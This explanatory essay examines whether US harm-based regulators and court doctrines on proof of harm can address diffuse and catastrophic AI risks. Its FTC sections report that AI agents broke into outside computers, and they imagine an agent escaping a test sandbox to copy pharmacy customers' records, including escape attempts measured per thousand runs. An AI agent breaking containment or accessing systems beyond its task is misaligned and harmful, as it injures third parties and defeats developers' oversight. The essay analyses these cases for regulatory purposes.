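# Harm-based regulation and its reach over diffuse and catastrophic AI risks

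## What harm-based regulators do, and the terms needed to judge them

Under harm-based regulation, an agency must show that an identified product or practice causes a specific harm, or is likely to, before it can require a change. The main American examples are the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) and, with an important difference for new medicines, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Whether their methods can deal with artificial intelligence has become a practical question because the White House's *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) advises Congress to create no new federal rulemaking body for AI and to rely instead on existing regulators in each sector and industry-led standards.

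### A drug, a pollutant and an attack

Suppose a million people take a new drug that injures the liver of one patient in ten thousand. About a hundred fall ill. Their doctors know who they are, what they took and when. Severe liver injury is rare enough in otherwise healthy people that a cluster stands out.

Now suppose a pollutant raises everyone's lifetime chance of cancer by one in a hundred thousand. Across 300 million people, that causes 3,000 extra cancers, thirty times the drug's toll. But about two in five Americans are diagnosed with cancer at some point in their lives, so the 3,000 cases are mixed in with some 120 million others, and no oncologist can tell which ones the pollutant caused.

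The last case is a biological attack that kills on a large scale, carried out with an AI system's help. No such attack has happened, and Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* attributes experts' disagreement about the risk to this. Homeland Security News Wire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1* finds no public evidence that an AI agent has independently started a biological-weapons project. But Digi24's *Inteligența artificială, folosită în experimente cu virusuri periculoase*, which relays reporting by the Guardian, describes a police investigation in India into an alleged plot whose members used chatbots to look up how to make ricin, a deadly toxin. It is unclear whether the chatbots' answers helped them.

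All three cases involve a hazard, which is something able to cause harm, however likely it is to do so. Risk combines the probability of a harm with its size, most simply by multiplying them. A poison in a sealed drum is a serious hazard but a small risk while the drum holds. EPA's *About Risk Assessment* describes risk as the chance of harmful effects from exposure to a "stressor", meaning any physical, chemical or biological entity that can harm people or ecosystems. The agency's procedure separates hazard from risk. It first asks whether exposure can raise the incidence of an illness such as cancer, which it calls hazard identification, and then works out how much illness results from different levels of exposure.

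Calculating expected harm requires a probability, and sometimes nobody has a defensible one. When people can list the possible outcomes but cannot responsibly assign probabilities to them, economists call this Knightian uncertainty, after Frank Knight, who wrote of "unmeasurable uncertainty" in 1921. If the attack would kill a million people, a yearly probability of one in a thousand implies an expected toll of 1,000 deaths a year, while a probability of one in a million implies one death. A decade without an attack would barely help to choose between these estimates, because it has a probability of about 99 per cent on the higher estimate and 99.999 per cent on the lower.

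Fry (2025), in *An Overview of the Risk-based Model of AI Governance*, goes further and argues that for some AI systems nobody can even list the possible outcomes, so using the word "risk" implies knowledge that nobody has. The American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a Washington think tank, concludes that ordinary risk management is not enough under Knightian uncertainty, and that decision-makers must compare the worst that could follow from releasing a system with the worst that could follow from withholding it, including lost benefits.

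The pollutant causes diffuse harm, which is small or hard to trace for each person but large when added up over a population or over time. AI may cause diffuse harm too. *Regulating Algorithmic Harms* describes injuries to privacy, autonomy, equality and safety that often take small, invisible forms, so they accumulate and escape oversight. One of its examples is a social media algorithm, built to raise engagement, that worsened addictive behaviour and mental illness among teenagers.

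The attack is a catastrophic risk, meaning a risk of very large and possibly irreversible loss. The threshold for such a loss is a matter of choice. A survey of 272 researchers by MIT FutureTech and the University of Queensland, reported by the Iraqi broadcaster Alsumaria in *الخبراء في حيرة بسبب مرض مميت يصممه الذكاء الاصطناعي*, set it at more than a million deaths or $100 billion in damage, while statutes use other thresholds.

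Writers on AI policy often confuse these terms. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute cites a Google DeepMind paper that uses "risk" and "harm" interchangeably, and warns that such confusion can lead to misguided laws and let companies neglect harms that are already happening.

### From injury to remedy

Agencies that control harm are more alike than their statutes suggest. Sparrow's *The Character of Harms* draws on more than fifteen years of work with regulatory executives at Harvard's Kennedy School. In one of his classes, in Brisbane, 61 officials from 26 professions, including fisheries protection, taxation and mine safety, readily agreed that their core tasks were of the same kind. He finds that the agencies' successes tend to involve problems larger than a single accident but narrower than a broad category like "air pollution". One OSHA office in New Jersey, for instance, took on dangerously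 high blood-lead levels among bridge painters.

Harm-based regulators name a harm, measure it, trace it to a source, choose a remedy, and then check whether the harm falls. Baby walkers, the wheeled frames in which infants push themselves around, are a good example because each step produced recorded figures or decisions.

Infants in walkers were falling down stairs, and hospitals could count the injuries. Nationwide Children's Hospital's *Injuries Associated with Infant Walkers Still Sending Children to the Emergency Department* (2018) reports 20,650 walker injuries among children younger than 15 months in 1990. The cause was also clear, since a walker could pass through a doorway and roll over the top step. According to Sparrow, the CPSC accepted that it could not justify a complete ban and instead worked on a revised voluntary standard for manufacturers. UTMB's *Baby walkers continue to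 be a dangerous choice* (2018) describes the resulting designs, in place since 1997, as too wide for most doors and fitted with brakes that stop them at the edge of a stair.

Between 1990 and 2003, infant walker injuries fell by 84.5 per cent and injuries from stair falls by 91 per cent, according to Healio (2018). Safety+Health's *Despite becoming safer, infant walkers should be banned, researchers conclude* reports that the CPSC made its requirements mandatory and stricter in 2010, with additions including a parking-brake test. Average yearly injuries were 22.7 per cent lower in the four years after that rule than in the four years before it.

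*Infant Walker–Related Injuries in the United States* (Sims, Chounthirath and colleagues, 2018) attributes only part of the later fall in injuries to the 2010 standard, since families may also have used walkers less and thrown old ones out. The Hospitalist adds that most of the drop came before the mandatory rule, and that the further decline of 38 per cent from 2003 to 2014 was not statistically significant. It is therefore hard to say how many injuries the mandatory rule prevented, even with one product, visible injuries and a national count. A clearer answer is unlikely for software that millions of people use in different ways.

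### Who has to prove what

The five agencies differ in when they step in and who must produce the evidence. The table simplifies, since most of them administer several laws.

| Agency | Harm covered | Before or after release | Burden of proof | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EPA | Damage to health and ecosystems from pollutants, pesticides and other chemicals | Before for pesticides and new chemicals; mostly after for pollutants | The agency for most pollution limits; the applicant for pesticides | Animal tests, population studies, exposure measurements |
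| OSHA | Injury and illness at work | Mostly after a hazard has entered workplaces | The agency | Inspections, injury records, exposure measurements, population studies |
| FTC | Unfair or deceptive business practices; unfair competition | After | The agency | Complaints, company documents, tests of advertising claims |
| CPSC | Injury from consumer products | Mostly after; children's products need testing before sale | The agency, for a mandatory rule or a ban | Emergency-department counts, reports from companies |
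| FDA (new drugs) | Unsafe or ineffective medicines | Before, with monitoring afterwards | The manufacturer | Controlled trials, then adverse-event reports |

The burden of proof determines what happens to a product that nobody has studied. The product stays on the market if the agency must prove it unsafe, but stays off if the manufacturer must prove it safe, as with new drugs. The drug rules are a form of approval regulation, which combines mandatory testing with a power to refuse release. Kaminski, in *Regulating the Risks of AI*, counts them among the most robust American examples of precaution, an approach more often associated with Europe.

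The CPSC is near the other end. Its *Regulations, Laws & Standards* describes its mission as protecting the public against "unreasonable risks of injury", and it can seek recalls and ban products in certain circumstances. But the Congressional Research Service's *The Consumer Product Safety Act* notes that the law usually requires the agency to defer to voluntary standards. The agency also relies on safety data that companies must submit, and it is so small that it will miss harms that are not obvious. Mondaq's *CPSC Notification Requirements, Recalls And Recent Enforcement Actions* puts its staff at about 545 in the 2024 fiscal year, with a budget request for 459 in 2026.

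### Five conditions

The walker campaign worked because the facts were favourable. Harm-based regulation needs five things to hold:

1. People recognise the harm as a harm.
2. It has already occurred, or researchers can provoke it safely in a test.
3. Somebody can count it.
4. Investigators can trace it to a product, a practice or a firm.
5. Somebody can repair the damage, or stop it in time.

Liver injury from a drug meets these conditions fairly well, although repair may require a transplant and comes too late for some patients. Diffuse and catastrophic risks fail different conditions, so Sparrow seems right to give "invisible harms" and "catastrophic harms" separate chapters.

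Diffuse harm is real and present, but it is hard to count and trace, and sometimes to recognise at all, because each person's share is too slight to complain about. Kaminski lists problems of causation, the build-up of small harms and the lack of physical injury among the reasons why American damages suits are unlikely to compensate people for AI-related losses of privacy. Better measurement can solve much of this. A study of a whole population can reveal excess illness that no single doctor could see, and an agency can then reduce exposure to the pollutant responsible without learning which patients it made ill. However, more people fall ill before the agency acts.

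Catastrophic risk has no such difficulty with recognition, since nobody disputes that a million deaths would be a harm. The difficulty is with counting, because the event has not happened and researchers may not start a pandemic to study its effects. The count is therefore zero, which is consistent with both probabilities in the example above. Tracing is also doubtful. Homeland Security News Wire's *Our Picks* carries a warning from the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense, an American advisory body, that the country is still not fully ready to determine responsibility for the next biological attack. Repair is impossible. *Irreparable Injury and the Limits of the Law of Torts* argues, about the law of damages in general, that a system built on reparation cannot deal with a wrong such as killing, which is beyond repair, so the law has to regulate the risk directly.

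The two problems therefore need separate answers. A larger health survey would find more of the pollutant's victims but would not make the probability of the attack any clearer. To address the attack, an agency would have to act on evidence other than recorded harm, such as laboratory tests of what a model can do, engineering estimates or expert forecasts, and a legislature would have to decide how much of that evidence is enough. Some dangers are of both kinds. Climate change is Kaminski's example of a harm that is hard to trace because so many actors cause it, and parts of the damage are also irreversible.

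### One model, many remits

A single AI product can fall under many agencies at once. A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model among the most capable of its time, and laws often define it by the computing power used to train it. Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026) explain in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* that language models are general because developers train them to fill in missing words across vast amounts of text, with no particular task in mind, and other firms then adapt them to their own tasks. The same model can help to screen job applicants, assess loans, tell children's stories, draft legal documents and write computer code. Each use brings different dangers and often falls under different laws. The same model may concern the CPSC when it is built into a talking toy and the FDA when it is built into diagnostic software.

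Wang and colleagues conclude that regulators should target uses and their effects. They argue that computing power and model size are easy to measure but are poor proxies for harms that depend on where the model is used. This is persuasive for lending or hiring, because lenders and employers already answer to a regulator. It is less persuasive for the attack, because an attacker applies for no licence and belongs to no regulated sector, and the developer may be the only party an agency could identify beforehand. Wang and colleagues' advice to examine the whole chain of events leading to a harm, and to strengthen the constraints along it, partly answers this objection. For example, controls on orders for synthetic DNA work regardless of which model the attacker used.

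AI may also change risks that existing regulators thought they understood. Gilbert + Tobin's *Are we missing how much AI will disrupt current regulatory model* gives the example of a nuclear regulator. AI systems that carry out cyberattacks could give more people access to nuclear materials, but the regulator has no authority over those systems. The White House framework recommends that national-security agencies have the technical capacity to understand frontier models and plan for the concerns they raise. But it does not recommend a power to block a model's release, and it would stop states from regulating AI development.

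## Legal decisions: how much proof of harm an agency needs

How much an American agency must prove before it acts depends on the statute it enforces and how the courts read it. The leading decision, from 1980, concerns benzene, a common solvent and petrol component that causes leukaemia at high exposures.

### The benzene ruling

OSHA limited benzene in workplace air to 10 parts per million (ppm) in 1971 and cut the limit to 1 ppm in 1978. By then several studies had linked benzene to leukaemia, but nearly all the evidence came from workers who had breathed much more than 10 ppm. In the main opinion in *Industrial Union Department, AFL-CIO v. American Petroleum Institute*, Stevens (1980) identified only one study with any sign of extra leukaemia at lower levels. Researchers at Dow Chemical had found three leukaemia deaths among 594 workers, compared with an expected 0.2, and none of the three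 men appeared to have breathed more than 9 ppm. The researchers did not regard this as proof, because all three had probably worked with other possible carcinogens and because no leukaemia deaths had turned up among workers with much higher exposures.

OSHA's general policy for carcinogens was to assume that every exposure carries some risk unless somebody proves otherwise, and to set the lowest limit that industry could meet without ruin. Under that policy, OSHA did not need evidence of leukaemia at 10 ppm, and it did not claim to know the risk at that level. It expected the new limit to reduce exposure for about 35,000 workers and to cost industry some $266 million in equipment and roughly $200 million in first-year running costs.

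The Supreme Court struck down the limit by five votes to four. The statute defines a safety standard as one "reasonably necessary or appropriate to provide safe or healthful employment". Stevens reasoned that "safe" does not mean "risk-free", since people don't consider driving or breathing city air unsafe. OSHA therefore had to find that exposure at the existing limit posed a "significant risk" of serious illness, and that a lower limit would reduce it. Stevens also put the burden of proof on OSHA, which had to show that a significant risk was more likely than not. OSHA had expected industry to prove that a safe level existed. Thousands of workplace substances are known or suspected carcinogens, and Stevens feared that OSHA's policy would let it impose enormous costs for little discernible benefit.

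Stevens gave two examples to illustrate "significant" risk. If a drink of chlorinated water carried a one-in-a-billion chance of fatal cancer, the risk clearly would not be significant. If regularly breathing petrol vapour containing 2 per cent benzene carried a one-in-a-thousand chance of death, a reasonable person might well act to reduce the risk. The two risks differ by a factor of a million, and Stevens left it to the agency to decide where between them a risk becomes significant.

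OSHA may have been closer to showing a significant risk than it realised. An industry witness had estimated that exposures at the time would cause at most two deaths every six years among about 30,000 workers, and OSHA refused to rely on the figure. Over a 45-year working life, that rate comes to 15 deaths, or one worker in 2,000, which is within a factor of two of Stevens's example of a risk worth acting on. OSHA could have adopted its opponents' upper estimate and found the risk significant, but it did not.

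Stevens's opinion gave OSHA more room to rely on uncertain science than the result suggests. He wrote that the requirement was not "a mathematical straitjacket" and that OSHA's evidence did not have to approach scientific certainty. The agency could make cautious assumptions about carcinogens if a body of reputable scientific thought supported them, and it did not have to wait for deaths. He did not say what evidence would have been enough, or whether the benefits of a limit must justify its costs.

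Only two other justices joined the part of the opinion that contains the burden of proof, the two illustrations and the remarks on uncertainty. Justice Powell agreed that OSHA needed a finding of significant risk but did not join that part. Justice Rehnquist supplied the fifth vote because he thought Congress had given away too much of its power to legislate. Justice Marshall, writing for the four dissenters, objected that the decision made workers bear the burden of medical uncertainty. His objection has some force, because OSHA then had to estimate the risk numerically and did not adopt the same 1 ppm limit until 1987, nine years after its first attempt.

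Stevens's examples are odds for one person, so they are hard to apply to a catastrophe. In the earlier example of a biological attack that would kill a million people, if the yearly probability is one in a thousand, one of 300 million Americans has about a one-in-4,000 chance of dying in such an attack over an 80-year life. If the yearly probability is one in a million, the chance is about one in 4 million. Both fall between Stevens's examples, so an agency could not use those examples to tell whether the risk was significant, even if it knew which estimate was right. Individual odds are also the same whether a million people die in one month or over decades.

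### Laws that let an agency act on danger

Congress has set lower thresholds elsewhere. The Clean Air Act requires EPA to limit emissions from new vehicles that, in the agency's judgment, cause or contribute to air pollution which "may reasonably be anticipated to endanger public health or welfare". EPA can therefore act on a forecast of harm. The word "contribute" also matters for diffuse harm, because EPA does not have to show that any one source would be harmful alone.

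In *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007) the Supreme Court held that greenhouse gases are air pollutants under the Clean Air Act. EPA had declined to regulate them, partly because of foreign policy concerns and a preference for other programmes. The Court held that the statute required EPA to base its decision on whether the gases endanger people. EPA could decline because of uncertainty only if the uncertainty was too great to allow a reasoned judgment.

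EPA answered in December 2009 with its "endangerment finding". According to National Law Review's *Significant Step Towards Deregulation*, the agency concluded that six greenhouse gases threaten current and future generations and that the combined emissions of new vehicles contribute to the threat. The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the finding in 2012, and EPA never had to identify anyone injured by a particular car.

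In February 2026 EPA repealed the finding and every federal greenhouse-gas standard for vehicles and engines, according to Jones Day's *Challenges to EPA's Repeal of the 2009 Endangerment Finding* (2026). Harvard's environmental and energy law programme (EELP) lists three grounds for the repeal. EPA claimed that it has no authority over pollutants without immediate and direct local or regional effects, that emissions from new American vehicles are too small to endanger anyone, and that regulating them is costly and futile. In its 2025 proposal, EPA had also argued that climate science was too uncertain, but EELP does not list that argument among the grounds for the final rule.

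The first two grounds would matter beyond climate policy if courts accepted similar reasoning under other statutes. An agency that must show a direct local effect, or a dangerous contribution from one category of source by itself, might be unable to regulate any source of a diffuse harm, even when the total harm is very large. Harvard EELP adds that if the courts agree that EPA has no authority, future administrations could not use the Act against greenhouse gases either.

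The legal challenges to the repeal are still undecided. Health and environmental groups, young people, an electric-vehicle association and a coalition of 24 states have sued. In August the parties argued over whether to postpone the main briefs until EPA had answered requests to reconsider, according to the docket in Climate Litigation Database's *American Public Health Association v. EPA* (2026). Lotshaw (2026), in *Youths Lose Bid To Stay Repeal Of Climate Finding*, reported that the D.C. Circuit refused on 5 October to suspend the repeal during the case, as the young plaintiffs had requested. The repeal therefore remains in force for now. Harvard EELP, in *Eliminating the Foundation* (2026), expects the dispute to reach the Supreme Court. EPA also repealed most of its carbon limits for power plants on 14 September, according to Danish, Fleming and Schultz (2026) in *EPA Rollback Puts Power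 Plant GHG Rules In Flux*. Setty (2026), in *Blue States Fight EPA Rollback Of Power Plant Climate Rules*, reported a challenge to that repeal led by New York.

Two other decisions from 2026 show how much the proof an agency needs depends on statutory wording. Superfund, the federal law on contaminated sites, lets EPA designate a substance as hazardous if its release "may present substantial danger". EPA designated PFOA and PFOS, two long-lasting industrial chemicals that studies have repeatedly linked to ill health, and the D.C. Circuit upheld the designation on 18 August. According to National Law Review's *EPA’s PFAS Superfund Rule Is Here to Stay*, the judges read the phrase to mean a substantial risk of harm that is scientifically possible. OSHA would almost certainly have met that test with benzene.

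EPA fared worse under the Toxic Substances Control Act, which authorises it to control "unreasonable" risks from chemicals. It had banned most uses of methylene chloride, a solvent whose fumes have killed people stripping paint. On 15 September the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, struck down the rule. K&L Gates' *Fifth Circuit Vacates EPA's Methylene-Chloride Risk-Management Rule Under TSCA* (2026) reports that the court found both the risk determination and the rule contrary to law and unsupported by substantial evidence. Evidence of deaths was not enough, because EPA also had to justify how it judged risk and how far its restrictions reached.

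### The FTC's unfairness test

Unlike these environmental laws, the FTC Act covers software, because it applies to most businesses whatever they sell. It prohibits unfair practices and deceptive ones, such as misleading claims that affect what people buy. The unfairness test has several elements, and the FTC must establish all of them.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) must show that a practice causes or is likely to cause substantial injury to consumers. "Likely" allows the agency to act before the injury occurs, but a mere possibility is not enough. Substantial injury usually means lost money or damaged health. The FTC's 1980 policy statement excludes trivial and speculative harm, but accepts that a small harm to many people can be substantial. In 1988 a federal appeals court applied this idea to Orkin, a pest-control company that had raised the annual fees on about 200,000 contracts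 after promising to keep them fixed. Each customer lost a modest sum, but Orkin collected more than $7 million, and the court upheld the FTC's finding of substantial injury.

This doctrine addresses one difficulty of diffuse harm, since nobody has to have suffered badly, but the harm can still be hard to measure. Orkin's accounts showed exactly what each customer had overpaid, whereas there would be no such record if a chatbot made a million users slightly lonelier. Under the 1980 statement, emotional harm alone will also not ordinarily make a practice unfair.

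The injury must also be one that consumers cannot reasonably avoid. A customer who can see a charge and cancel in time may have no case, but a patient usually cannot inspect a hospital's data security or move their medical records elsewhere.

Finally, the benefits to consumers or to competition must not outweigh the injury. The outcome depends heavily on whether the FTC weighs an entire AI product, whose benefits will often be large, or one careless feature or shortcut, whose benefits may be little more than the money the company saved.

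### Rytr and the problem of potential misuse

The FTC applied the test to a generative AI tool in 2024 and later reversed itself. Rytr sells an AI writing assistant that had a function for generating customer reviews. According to Hogan Lovells' *In rare move FTC sets aside Rytr order for burdening AI innovation*, the FTC alleged that the function wrote detailed, genuine-sounding reviews from minimal input, and that some subscribers had generated tens of thousands of them. The FTC concluded that the function's only likely use was to produce fake reviews. Its complaint accused Rytr of unfairness and of giving others the means to deceive. Rytr settled, and the December 2024 order banned it from offering any service that generates reviews or testimonials.

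On 22 December 2025 the FTC set the order aside by a 2–0 vote, with Rytr's consent. Inside Privacy's *FTC Sets Aside Rytr Final Order* describes this as the agency's first action under the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, which called for a review of past FTC orders that might burden AI innovation.

In the FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order*, the commissioners found that the complaint had not adequately alleged any injury, or even a likely one. It did not allege that any customer had published a false review, or that Rytr knew of one. The commissioners also thought that the complaint had failed the balancing test, because it offered no evidence that the function lacked legitimate uses and acknowledged one such use, writing a first draft for a real customer to edit. The order repeats an objection that Andrew Ferguson, now the FTC's chairman, made in his dissent from the 2024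 complaint. He warned against treating an AI tool as illegal "merely because of the possibility that someone might use it for fraud". By the same reasoning, he argued, the FTC could prosecute the makers of pencils and typewriters. Mondaq's *FTC Sets Aside Rytr LLC Final Order* quotes Christopher Mufarrige, the head of the FTC's consumer-protection bureau, who similarly objected to condemning a technology for its potential misuse.

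Much of this is convincing as a criticism of the 2024 complaint. The statute requires likely injury, and the FTC had not shown what happened to the reviews after Rytr produced them, though it could have searched shopping sites for text that matched Rytr's output. The ban was also broad enough to stop honest customers from using the tool.

The comparison with pencils is weaker. A pencil maker does not know what its customers write, whereas the FTC said that Rytr's records showed the volume of reviews. Few people have bought enough things to write tens of thousands of honest reviews, so it was reasonable to infer that some subscribers intended to deceive. The courts have also accepted unfairness cases against companies whose customers committed the fraud. In *FTC v. Neovi* (2010) a federal appeals court held a company liable because its website let people create cheques on bank accounts they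 did not control. In that case the FTC had abundant evidence of actual fraud, which it lacked against Rytr. But a shopper misled by a fake review rarely discovers it, so if the FTC waits for identified victims it will miss much of the harm. A limit on the number of reviews per subscriber might have reduced the danger without banning the function.

The reversal does not bind courts, and a future commission could disagree with it. It indicates that the present FTC wants evidence that somebody is using a product to cause harm before it considers harm "likely", and that the product's ability to cause harm is not enough. That would be a serious obstacle to any case based only on laboratory tests of what a model could help a terrorist do.

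### The investigation of OpenAI, Anthropic and others

The FTC is now investigating the largest AI developers. It confirmed the investigation on 30 September 2026, a day after technology executives signed a self-regulatory accord at the White House (Ruberry, 2026, *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms*). Keith (2026), in *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks*, reported that the FTC had not said whether it had found any violation. The confirmation followed disclosures that AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision, had broken into outside computers or tried to.

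In October the FTC subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic. Curi (2026) broke the news in *Scoop* on 15 October, and the agency confirmed it to CBS News (*FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, 2026). Each subpoena is more than 50 pages long and covers security incidents, safeguards, marketing materials and privacy policies, according to The News' *OpenAI, Anthropic subpoenaed by FTC over AI safety incidents and consumer harms*. The FTC reportedly plans to question senior executives under oath. Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* adds that other AI companies may receive subpoenas later, and that eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October under consumer-protection laws. A subpoena requests evidence and does not mean the FTC has concluded that either company broke the law.

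The News reports that Ferguson suggested in September that developers should be liable for harm when agents they instruct in cybersecurity tests end up hacking someone. This conflicts less with Rytr than it first appears to, because the developer in such a test chose the task, the safeguards and the connection to the internet, while Rytr's customers decided what to do with its reviews.

### An agent that breaks into someone else's computers

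Suppose a developer is testing an AI agent's hacking skills on practice machines. The agent escapes the test environment, gets into an online pharmacy's computers and copies the records of 100,000 customers. The developer did not intend this and has no dealings with the pharmacy.

The pharmacy's customers are the obvious consumers. It should not matter that they have never used the developer's products, because the FTC Act's protection is not limited to a company's own customers. The pharmacy might also count, because the FTC has treated small businesses as consumers in earlier cases. That argument would be harder to make for a large corporation.

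The injury could include fraud against the customers, the time they spend protecting their accounts and the exposure of sensitive prescriptions. If criminals obtained the data, the FTC would have a familiar case. If the agent's copy never left the developer's servers and the developer deleted it within an hour, the FTC would need to show that harm was likely or that the exposure was itself an injury. The pharmacy's weak security would probably not excuse the developer, since a practice can cause an injury without being the only cause. In *FTC v. Wyndham* (2015), a federal appeals court let the FTC pursue a hotel group over poor data security even though criminals had stolen the data.

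The customers could not reasonably have avoided the harm, because they did not know about the test. Whether the benefits outweighed the harm would be more contentious. The developer would argue that testing hacking skills makes AI safer. The FTC could accept this and still object to running such tests with a route to the open internet. It would then compare the injury with the cost of better isolation, which might be small.

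An FTC order could require the developer to isolate its tests, monitor its agents, report escapes and pay for outside assessments. The order would have to be specific. In 2018 an appeals court overturned an order requiring LabMD, a medical laboratory, to have a reasonable security programme, because the order did not make clear what the company had to do. The FTC generally cannot fine a company for its first unfair practice, so the developer would face fines only if it violated the order. A ban on releasing the model would be much harder to defend, since the injury came from the test.

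The FTC could also allege deception if the developer had advertised that its agents could not act outside their instructions. It would not need to prove that the false claim caused substantial injury. The subpoenas' requests for marketing materials would fit such a case.

Now suppose the isolation worked and the agent only tried to get out. A single blocked attempt is weak evidence of likely injury. But if agents try to escape in three of every thousand runs, a developer planning a million runs should expect about 3,000 attempts. If the failure rate of the barriers has been measured, the FTC could estimate how many attempts would succeed. This evidence wouldn't require anyone to be hurt, and it would be far better than what the 2024 complaint offered against Rytr.

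### Private suits over harm that has not happened

People who fear harm from an AI system cannot easily sue in the FTC's place. A private plaintiff in federal court needs "standing", which requires a concrete injury that the defendant caused and the court can remedy. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), a credit bureau had wrongly flagged 8,185 people as possible matches for names on a government list of terrorists and other criminals, and had sent reports on 1,853 of them to businesses. The Supreme Court held that only those 1,853 could seek damages over the false alerts, because the risk that somebody would see the others' alerts had not materialised. A risk of future harm can support a request for an injunction if the harm is sufficiently imminent and substantial, but the risk alone cannot support a claim for damages.

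Standing requirements also limit challenges to regulators. On 19 November 2026 the Fifth Circuit dismissed every challenge to EPA's ban on several uses of asbestos. National Law Review's *Fifth Circuit Dismisses Challenges to EPA’s Asbestos Rule for Lack of Standing* reports that unions and health groups, which wanted a stricter rule, had made only general claims about increased exposure. Trade associations, which wanted a weaker rule, also lacked standing because they had not supplied evidence of injury to a member.

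A citizen who worries that a model will help someone start a pandemic therefore has little chance of establishing standing in federal court. A state may have a better chance, as Massachusetts did in the greenhouse-gas case, partly because rising seas were already taking its coastline. But no state can yet show a similar loss from an AI-assisted attack. State courts set their own rules on standing, and some are more permissive than federal courts.

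### What the law allows before anyone is hurt

The FTC does not need standing of this kind, because Congress has authorised it to enforce the law on the public's behalf. It can demand documents and testimony without first proving an injury. It can act against false claims about safety and ask a court to stop a company that is "about to violate" the law. If it had evidence of how often a dangerous behaviour occurs and how often safeguards fail, it could plausibly require better safeguards before anyone is harmed.

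The FTC would struggle to block a model because of a catastrophe to which nobody can assign a probability. The FTC Act requires future harm to be "likely", which is hard to show when experts' estimates differ by a factor of a thousand. Congress has used other wording in other laws. If it gave an agency power over AI models that "may present substantial danger", the Superfund decision suggests that courts could accept credible scientific evidence that a disaster is possible. Congress would then have to decide what the agency could do with such a finding, since a threshold low enough to cover an unprecedented attack might also cover many harmless models.

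## Incident reports: learning from injuries after they happen

The FTC withdrew its order against Rytr partly because nobody had identified a shopper harmed by a fake review. The FDA, by contrast, receives many reports of injury but has to work out which injuries a product caused. When it launched a combined database in March 2026, the FDA said it had been processing about 6 million adverse-event reports a year. An adverse event is an injury or malfunction reported after a product is used, whether or not the product caused it.

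### From a report to a recall

Reports about medical devices come from patients, doctors, hospitals and manufacturers. Manufacturers must report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions, usually within 30 days (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025, *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*). They must report a malfunction if it would be likely to cause death or serious injury if it happened again, even if it hurt nobody the first time.

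One report rarely shows that a drug caused an illness, because patients fall ill for many reasons. Analysts therefore compare the reports with a background rate. Suppose the FDA has 500 reports about a new painkiller, and 25 of them (5 per cent) mention a heart attack. If heart attacks make up 1 per cent of the reports about all other drugs, the painkiller's share is five times the background rate. Two heart attacks in 40 reports would also come to 5 per cent but could easily be chance, so the statistical software moves estimates based on small numbers towards the background rate. Analysts commonly flag a drug if even the low end of the estimated range for the ratio between the two rates is at least two.

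When reports suggest a possible link between a drug and an illness that deserves investigation, regulators call it a "signal". Reviewers read the reports to see whether the illness began after the patient took the drug, whether it ended after the patient stopped taking it, and what else could explain it. They may then look for the same pattern in health records or require the manufacturer to run a study. If the evidence supports the link, the FDA can change the drug's label, warn doctors or press for the drug's withdrawal. For a device, the usual outcome is a recall, which the manufacturer normally starts voluntarily and which may involve only a software correction.

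### A rare injury and a common one

The German company Chemie Grünenthal began selling thalidomide as a sedative in 1957, and many pregnant women took it for morning sickness. *Thalidomide-induced teratogenesis* estimates that more than 10,000 children were born with severe defects between 1957 and 1962. The most recognisable injury was phocomelia, in which a baby's hands grow straight from the shoulders.

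Phocomelia had been so rare that doctors immediately began looking for a cause. They considered heredity, pollution and nuclear radiation before the German physician Widukind Lenz made the connection with thalidomide in November 1961, according to *Helen B. Taussig (1898-1986)*. A second clinician independently raised the same concern, and *Life situation of women impaired by Thalidomide embryopathy in North Rhine-Westphalia* credits both with the drug's withdrawal in Germany. A handful of such births in one place was unusual enough for them to notice without a database or a count of users, but the drug had already been on sale for four years.

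An earlier warning about thalidomide concerned a different injury. *Socio-historical analysis of the social importance of pharmacovigilance* describes a letter to the *British Medical Journal* from a doctor, Leslie Florence, whose patients had developed tingling feet and hands after months on the drug. Frances Kelsey, who was reviewing thalidomide for the FDA, cited nerve damage when she asked the American applicant for more evidence. The FDA did not clear the drug for sale at the time, so a fairly minor injury helped keep it off the American market before anyone knew about its worst effect.

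Regulators approved the arthritis painkiller Vioxx (rofecoxib) in 1999. More than 80 million people took it before its manufacturer, Merck, withdrew it in September 2004 because it raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes. Heart attacks are common among older people with arthritis, so a doctor who saw one had little reason to suspect the drug. If 1 per cent of such patients had a heart attack each year and a drug raised this to 1.5 per cent, a doctor with 20 patients on the drug would see a heart attack about every three years instead of every five, a difference nobody would notice.

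The reporting systems did not reveal the danger in time either. *Can Electronic Health Records Databases Complement Spontaneous Reporting System Databases?* (Patadia, Schuemie and colleagues, 2018) examined the World Health Organization's international collection of reports. The collection contained no report naming Vioxx as the suspected cause of a heart attack until the last quarter of 2003, and the statistical signal crossed its threshold a year later, after the drug had been withdrawn. The collection eventually held 2,422 such reports. About 93 per cent concerned heart attacks from before the withdrawal, and people apparently reported these only after the danger had become news.

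A clinical trial had detected the danger much earlier. In June 2000 the FDA received results showing that 0.5 per cent of patients on Vioxx had heart attacks, compared with 0.1 per cent of those on naproxen, an older painkiller. The initial explanation was that naproxen protects the heart. A label warning followed in April 2002, and Merck withdrew the drug after another trial compared it with a placebo. Much of the delay therefore came from how people interpreted the evidence they already had.

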